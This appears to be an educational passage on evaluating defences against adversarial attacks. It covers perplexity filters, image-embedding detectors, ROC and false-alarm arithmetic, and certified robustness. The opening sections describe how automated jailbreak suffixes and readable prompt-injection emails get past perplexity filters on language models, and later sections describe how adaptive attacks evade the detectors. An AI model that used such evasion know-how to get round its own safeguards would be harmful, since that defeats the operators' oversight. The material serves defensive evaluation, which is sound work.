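Some text detectors ignore meaning and look for unusual wording. Automated attacks often add a string of tokens to a request, called a suffix, that looks like gibberish to a person. A language model can measure how unlikely such a string is by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ )

Here n is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to token i given the tokens before it. The perplexity is 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1, and 10,000 if every token has a probability of 0.0001. The filter rejects any text whose perplexity is above a threshold.

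A filter that measures the perplexity of a whole message can miss a short adversarial suffix if the message is long. If 90 ordinary tokens each have a probability of 0.1 and 10 gibberish tokens each have one of 0.0001, the perplexity of the whole message is only about 20. A windowed filter measures short stretches separately, and a window that covers just the suffix has a perplexity of 10,000.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested both kinds of filter on suffixes from an automated attack. Both filters detected every suffix and accepted every request in a comparison set without suffixes. An attacker who took the filter into account got past it much more often, although the windowed version was harder to evade. The filters may also reject unusual but harmless text.

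Perplexity is a poor guide to meaning. GPT-2, an early language model, gives "This film is good" a perplexity of about 137 and "This film is bad" about 237. Misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises the first sentence's perplexity to 1,045 without changing its meaning. A filter with a threshold of 500 would reject the harmless typo and accept the sentence with the opposite meaning.

The suffix has high perplexity because of the method that produced it, and a harmful request can have low perplexity. The attack searches for tokens that change the model's answer, and the result is often gibberish unless the attack's objective also rewards readable text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a perplexity filter on emails containing hidden instructions for Google's Gemini model. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text,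 but poorly against one that produces readable text. An image detector trained on one attack can similarly miss an attack that leaves a different trace.

### Perturbed images in image-text models

Tests of models that take both images and text can again use a pixel budget. An attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 without altering what a person sees, and can use the gradient to choose the changes. Testing a detector of perturbed images is also simpler than testing the model's answers, because it doesn't need a judge to score the output.

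One common type of image-text model, which includes CLIP, turns images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings and is trained to give matching pairs similar embeddings. To classify an image, it compares the image's embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest. Other models, including ALBEF and TCL, also combine the image and text into a joint embedding.

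*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied four familiar scores to these embeddings: the average distance to the nearest clean examples (k-NN), local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), kernel density and the Mahalanobis distance. The attacks took 10 steps within an L∞ limit of 8/255, and some also changed one token of the text. For a version of CLIP that uses a convolutional network, all four scores had an AUC of at least 96% on five image classification datasets.

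They also offer a proof that adversarial embeddings should lie farther from clean ones, but it assumes that the attacker moves the embeddings as far as possible from the clean distribution. An attacker who knows about the detector has good reason not to do that, so the proof doesn't cover this harder case.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested that case with an attack that also tried to lower the detector's score. The attack and the detector used different sets of clean images for comparison. The table gives the AUC for attacks on the image embedding, in percent, before and after the attacker took the detector into account. The task was to match images with captions from the Flickr30k and COCO collections.

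| Model | k-NN, Flickr30k | k-NN, COCO | LID, Flickr30k | LID, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, convolutional | 100 → 68 | 100 → 74 | 98 → 84 | 100 → 93 |
| CLIP, transformer | 100 → 61 | 100 → 68 | 99 → 32 | 100 → 84 |
| ALBEF | 100 → 51 | 99 → 72 | 95 → 72 | 92 → 90 |
| TCL | 96 → 51 | 98 → 74 | 91 → 77 | 89 → 89 |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that GeoDetect still reliably separates adversarial images from clean ones. The k-NN results contradict this, with AUCs as low as 51%. LID did better, especially on COCO, but for one version of CLIP its AUC fell to 32%, which is worse than guessing.

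Even LID's better results may be too high. When the attack targeted ALBEF's joint embedding on Flickr30k, LID's AUC was 74% against the ordinary attack and 90% against one that took the detector into account. The second attack should be harder to detect, so it was probably badly tuned. It gave the detector's score a fixed weight of 0.1. It also calculated LID from 20 neighbours, while the CLIP detectors used 100, so against CLIP it was optimized to lower a somewhat different score.

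### A detector built on sparse features

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, a detector for models that answer questions about images. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's internal signals as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and to reconstruct the signals from them. SAEgis uses 32,768 features, with 64 active at a time. The developers attached it to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small public model, and worked as follows:

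1. Train the autoencoder on ordinary data, without attack examples.
2. Run 800 clean and 100 adversarial images through the model, and pick the 256 features whose activity rises most on the adversarial ones.
3. Count how many of these features are active in each part of a new image, and take the average.
4. Flag the image if the average exceeds a threshold that 98% of a separate set of clean images stay below.

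The last step sets a target false positive rate of 2%. The best version averages the counts from three layers of the model, and the table shows its results in percent. Precision is the share of flagged images that are adversarial, recall is the true positive rate, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The figures for unseen attacks are averages of the published results for each dataset.

| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
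|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, same attack | 97.7 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| New data, same attack | 93.1 | 96.2 | 94.4 |
| Same data, unseen attack | 98.6 | 95.8 | 97.2 |

A simpler detector that compares the model's internal signals directly did about as well on the same data and on unseen attacks, but its F1 dropped to 82.2% on new data. Sparse features therefore help mainly with new kinds of image.

However, the false positive rate can be far above 2% on new data. When the developers chose the features and threshold using medical images and tested the detector on everyday pictures, it had 100% recall and 81.9% precision against one attack. The test had equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, so the detector wrongly flagged about 22% of the clean ones. The threshold also came from only 100 clean images, so two or three unusual pictures could move it.

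The results on unseen attacks depend on combining layers. A version that used only one late layer caught 28% to 58% of the images altered by these attacks. The developers chose the features using an older attack and tested them on two newer ones. The two newer attacks activate almost the same features, so the test is closer to one unseen attack than two.

The developers report no adaptive test. None of the three attacks was designed to evade SAEgis, so the high scores do not show how it would perform against an attacker who tries to keep the feature count low. GeoDetect's k-NN score also had an AUC close to 100% in many tests before the attacker took it into account.

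## Reporting the result and setting the alarm threshold

Most detectors give each input a suspicion score and raise an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean inputs. An invented detector might give these results:

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 10% |

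### Reading an ROC curve

An ROC curve plots these pairs for every possible threshold, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. The three rows above are three points on one curve. A perfect detector's curve reaches the top left corner, where the detector catches every attack and flags no clean inputs. The curve of a detector that guesses at random follows the diagonal, because the detector flags attacks and clean inputs at the same rate. To use the curve, an operator picks the highest acceptable false positive rate and reads off the share of attacks caught at that rate.

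The area under the curve (AUC) averages over all false positive rates, including those that no operator would accept. Two very different detectors can therefore have the same AUC:

- Detector A scores 80% of attacks above every clean input, and scores the other attacks just like clean inputs.
- Detector B scores 80% of clean inputs below every attack, and scores the other clean inputs just like attacks.

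Two detectors can have the same AUC but catch very different shares of attacks at a low false positive rate. Detector A scores 80% of attacks above every clean input but can't distinguish the other 20% from clean inputs. Detector B scores every attack above 80% of clean inputs but can't distinguish attacks from the other 20%. Both have an AUC of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. At a 1% false positive rate, detector A catches about 80% of attacks, while detector B catches only 5%, because 1% of all clean inputs is 5% of those that look like attacks, and the same threshold flags 5% of the attacks. Tramèr left out detectors whose developers had published only an AUC, because it gives no useful bound on robust accuracy.

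Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, and preferably the whole ROC curve. The result also needs the name of the attack, because detection rates vary between attacks. At a false positive rate below 1%, the dropout detector caught 96% of MNIST examples made with two weak attacks, FGSM and JSMA, but the adaptive attack later got past it 98% of the time.

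The detection rate and false-positive rate should both describe the complete system. One detector that Carlini and Wagner tested passes each image through a series of classifiers and rejects it if any of them flags it. Its developers reported that the first stage caught 80% of attacks with no false positives. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the full series wrongly flagged 92% of clean MNIST images and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images. False alarms accumulate quickly across stages. If five independent stages each flag 40% of clean images, only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, pass all five.

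### Why most alarms can be false

A 1% false positive rate is convenient for comparing detectors, but it can be far too high for a working system. Suppose a service receives one million inputs, of which 100 are adversarial, and uses the threshold of 0.7. The detector catches 90 of the 100 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean inputs, which is 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

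90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%.

Catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1.0%. To make half the alarms real, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.009%, or one clean input in 11,000. The threshold of 0.9 lowers that rate, giving 60 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, but 94% of its alarms are still false.

Plain accuracy does not show the problem. The detector with a threshold of 0.7 classifies 99.0% of inputs correctly, but a detector that never raises an alarm classifies 99.99% correctly.

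Very low false positive rates are also hard to measure. If a detector flags none of n clean inputs, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that its false positive rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.009% would take more than 33,000 clean inputs with no false alarms, but the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images.

### Why a 90% detection rate may not last

The 90% detection rate applies to the attacks in the test, but attackers can change their behaviour. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting past the detector, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within seven attempts and a 90% chance within 22. Real attempts are not independent, because a blocked attacker may keep failing for the same reason or may learn from each failure and succeed sooner.

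Attackers can also switch to whatever the detector misses. Suppose 90 of the 100 attacks use a method that the detector always catches, and 10 use a method that it never catches. Once the attackers using the first method notice that the second is succeeding and switch to it, the detection rate falls from 90% to zero without any change to the detector, and the false alarms continue as before.

### Responding to an alarm

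The right threshold depends on what the system does after an alarm. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 in the example lets 30 more attacks through and avoids about 9,000 false alarms. The lower threshold is therefore worth using only if a missed attack is more than about 300 times as harmful as a false alarm.

Rejecting the input is the easiest response for the operator, but it can inconvenience ordinary users. A website can ask someone to upload a different photograph, but a malware scanner that blocks a legitimate program may stop somebody from working. Attackers also learn from a rejection that their attempt failed, which helps them search for one that works.

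If a person takes 30 seconds to check each alarm, the 10,089 alarms at the threshold of 0.7 take 84 hours, and only about one in 112 is a real attack. A reviewer who sees so few attacks may start approving inputs without looking properly. Reviewers usually can't see the perturbation, so they should check whether the system's label fits the picture.

Switching to a safe mode suits machines that can stop or hand over control without danger, but it requires a very low false positive rate. At a rate of 1%, a vehicle that classifies ten camera images a second would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average, and an unexpected stop on a motorway could cause an accident.

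Some attackers want to trigger the alarm. Someone who wants to stop a vehicle or overload the reviewers needs only inputs that the detector flags, whether or not they fool the classifier. Sending 10,000 of them would double the reviewers' work in the example. Flagged inputs don't count as failures in robust accuracy with detection, so an evaluator should also measure how small a change can set off the alarm.

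*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes an attack on its own system, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes a vote, and abstains if the vote is too close. An attacker can perturb an image so that just over half the copies get one label and just under half get another, which makes the system abstain most of the time. Without an attack, it abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

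### A guarantee instead of an attack

This voting method, called randomized smoothing, can also prove that no small perturbation changes the system's answer. The system adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each number in the image, runs an ordinary classifier on the result, and repeats this many times. It returns the most common label. If the top label has probability p_A under this noise and the runner-up has probability p_B, no perturbation with an L2 size below

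R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a normally distributed value has a 90% chance of being less than 1.28 standard deviations above its average. If σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of noisy copies "panda" and 10% "gibbon", R is about 0.64.

The guarantee works because a small perturbation moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. After a perturbation of size r, the share of copies labelled "panda" is at least

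Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ ).

In the example, a perturbation of size 0.5 can lower that share from 90% to about 61%, and lowering it to 50% takes a perturbation of size at least 0.64. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. The proof assumes nothing else about the classifier, so it covers adaptive attacks that nobody has invented yet.

A larger σ can give a larger guaranteed radius, but it also hides more of the picture. The classifier usually has to learn from noisy images too. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) includes figures for an older version of the method that uses a different kind of noise and the L1 distance, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. At an L1 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, training on noisy images raised the share of images that were correctly classified and certified from 12.8%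 to 60.4%.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower limit from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false guarantee for that image. The estimate took 110 seconds per ImageNet image, while an ordinary prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. The number of copies also limits the radius R. Even if every copy gets the same label, R is at most about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies and about 2.5σ with 1,000.

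### Current certified figures

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a guaranteed radius at least as large as the budget. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised certified accuracy by passing each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, before classifying it. This made it possible to use an ordinary, highly accurate classifier without retraining it.

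Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build *LipNeXt* from layers that never enlarge a change, so the network's output can't change by more than the L2 size of the change to its input. This guarantee doesn't rely on random noise. If such a network has two classes and its score is 0.7 above the boundary, no perturbation with an L2 size below 0.7 can change the label. For an ordinary network, a developer can bound the change in output by multiplying the limits of the individual layers, but the bound is often too loose to be useful. For example, thirty layers that could each enlarge a change by 10% would allow a seventeenfold increase.

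The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| L2 budget | Smoothing, 2019 | Smoothing with a diffusion model, 2022 | LipNeXt, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | – | – | 41.2 (57.0) |
| 0.5 | 49 (67) | 71.1 (82.8) | – |
| 1.0 | 37 (57) | 54.3 (77.1) | 22.4 (41.0) |
| 2.0 | 19 (57) | 29.5 (60.0) | – |
| 3.0 | 12 (44) | 13.1 (60.0) | – |

On CIFAR-10, the best diffusion version certified 79.3% at a budget of 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5. LipNeXt reached 68.6% at 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42. Smoothing therefore scores higher on both datasets, but LipNeXt's guarantees have no chance of error and don't require thousands of runs per image.

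Smoothing has improved since 2022. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that the diffusion model misjudges some of the noise and gives the classifier images unlike those it was trained on. They trained the classifier on the worst of these mistakes and report record results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and reports certification nearly ten times as fast.

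These budgets are small. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change one number in an ImageNet image by about 127 brightness levels. If the attacker changes all 150,528 numbers equally, each can change by only a third of a level. RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows each number to change by four levels, so a certificate at L2 0.5 doesn't cover that test.

### What a certificate leaves open

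The position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) warns that users may read too much into the word "guarantee". A certificate proves that the label stays the same for nearby inputs, but the label may be wrong. A classifier that labels every image "gibbon" would receive a certificate for every image. An attacker who can make a large enough change to an image of a panda can also give it a certified "gibbon" label.

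They conclude that the only reliable warning of an attack is a failure to certify the input. This fits Tramèr's proof that a robust classifier can serve as a detector, because a system can reject any input it can't certify.

Cullen and colleagues also advise developers to keep certificates away from untrusted users, because an attacker can use the radius to narrow the search. They accept that an incomplete guarantee can still improve security, but fear that users will then neglect other protection. Stating the distance and budget clearly would reduce that risk and take the developer little effort.

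Certification and attacks together give a range for a system's true robust accuracy. If certified accuracy is 45% and accuracy under attack is 60% for the same system, distance and budget, the true robust accuracy is between those two figures. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared the two for a system that looks for malicious network traffic. Accuracy under attack was higher in every case, by up to 30 points, which agrees with the theory. But the gap is hard to interpret because the attacks came from a substitute model and used a different distance, and the accuracy under attack left out inputs that the system already misclassified.

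### A model report

The invented report below covers a CIFAR-10 classifier with a detector. All attacks start from the 8,820 test images that the system accepts and labels correctly when clean.

| Part | What the evaluators report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The system labels at least 85% of the 10,000 test images correctly when clean. For at least 55%, it also labels correctly or rejects every version within the budget. |
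| Attacker | May change each pixel value by up to 8/255 and wants any wrong label. Knows the classifier, detector and threshold, and can compute gradients without limit. |
| Clean images | The system accepts 8,820 and labels them correctly. The detector flags 100, a false positive rate of 1%. The developers set its threshold on separate images. |
| Oblivious attack | AutoAttack with standard settings fools the classifier on 4,200 images. The detector flags 3,780 of them, or 90%. |
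| First adaptive attack | PGD on a weighted sum of two losses, with 200 steps and five weights, gets past the whole system on 900 images. On most others it lowers the detector's score much further than necessary and leaves the label unchanged. |
| Second adaptive attack | Selective and orthogonal steps, with 1,000 steps and ten restarts, fool the classifier on 4,000 images. The detector flags 1,000 of them, or 25%. |
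| Checks on the second attack | It finds 97% of planted examples in both the regular and inverted tests. It always succeeds without a perturbation limit. Doubling the steps adds 20 successes, which the worst case includes. |
| Worst case | At least one attack gets past the system on 3,100 images. That leaves 5,720, so robust accuracy with detection is 57.2%. |
| Certified lower bound | None. |
| Released material | Code, parameters, threshold, attack settings and the 3,100 successful images. |

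The report should include the first adaptive attack, even though it did badly, so that readers can see what the evaluators tried and why they changed their method. Somebody else may also notice a better way to fix the attack. Anyone can use the released images to confirm the 3,100 failures without repeating the search.

The result also passes Tramèr's check, since 57.2% is well below the 79% that the best classifiers had reached at half the budget.

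Advertising that a detector "catches 90% of attacks" would be misleading, because that figure holds only for attackers who ignore the detector. The evidence supports a narrower statement: "On these 10,000 images, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, robust accuracy with detection is at most 57.2%. None of our attacks reduced it below the 55% we claim, but a stronger one might."
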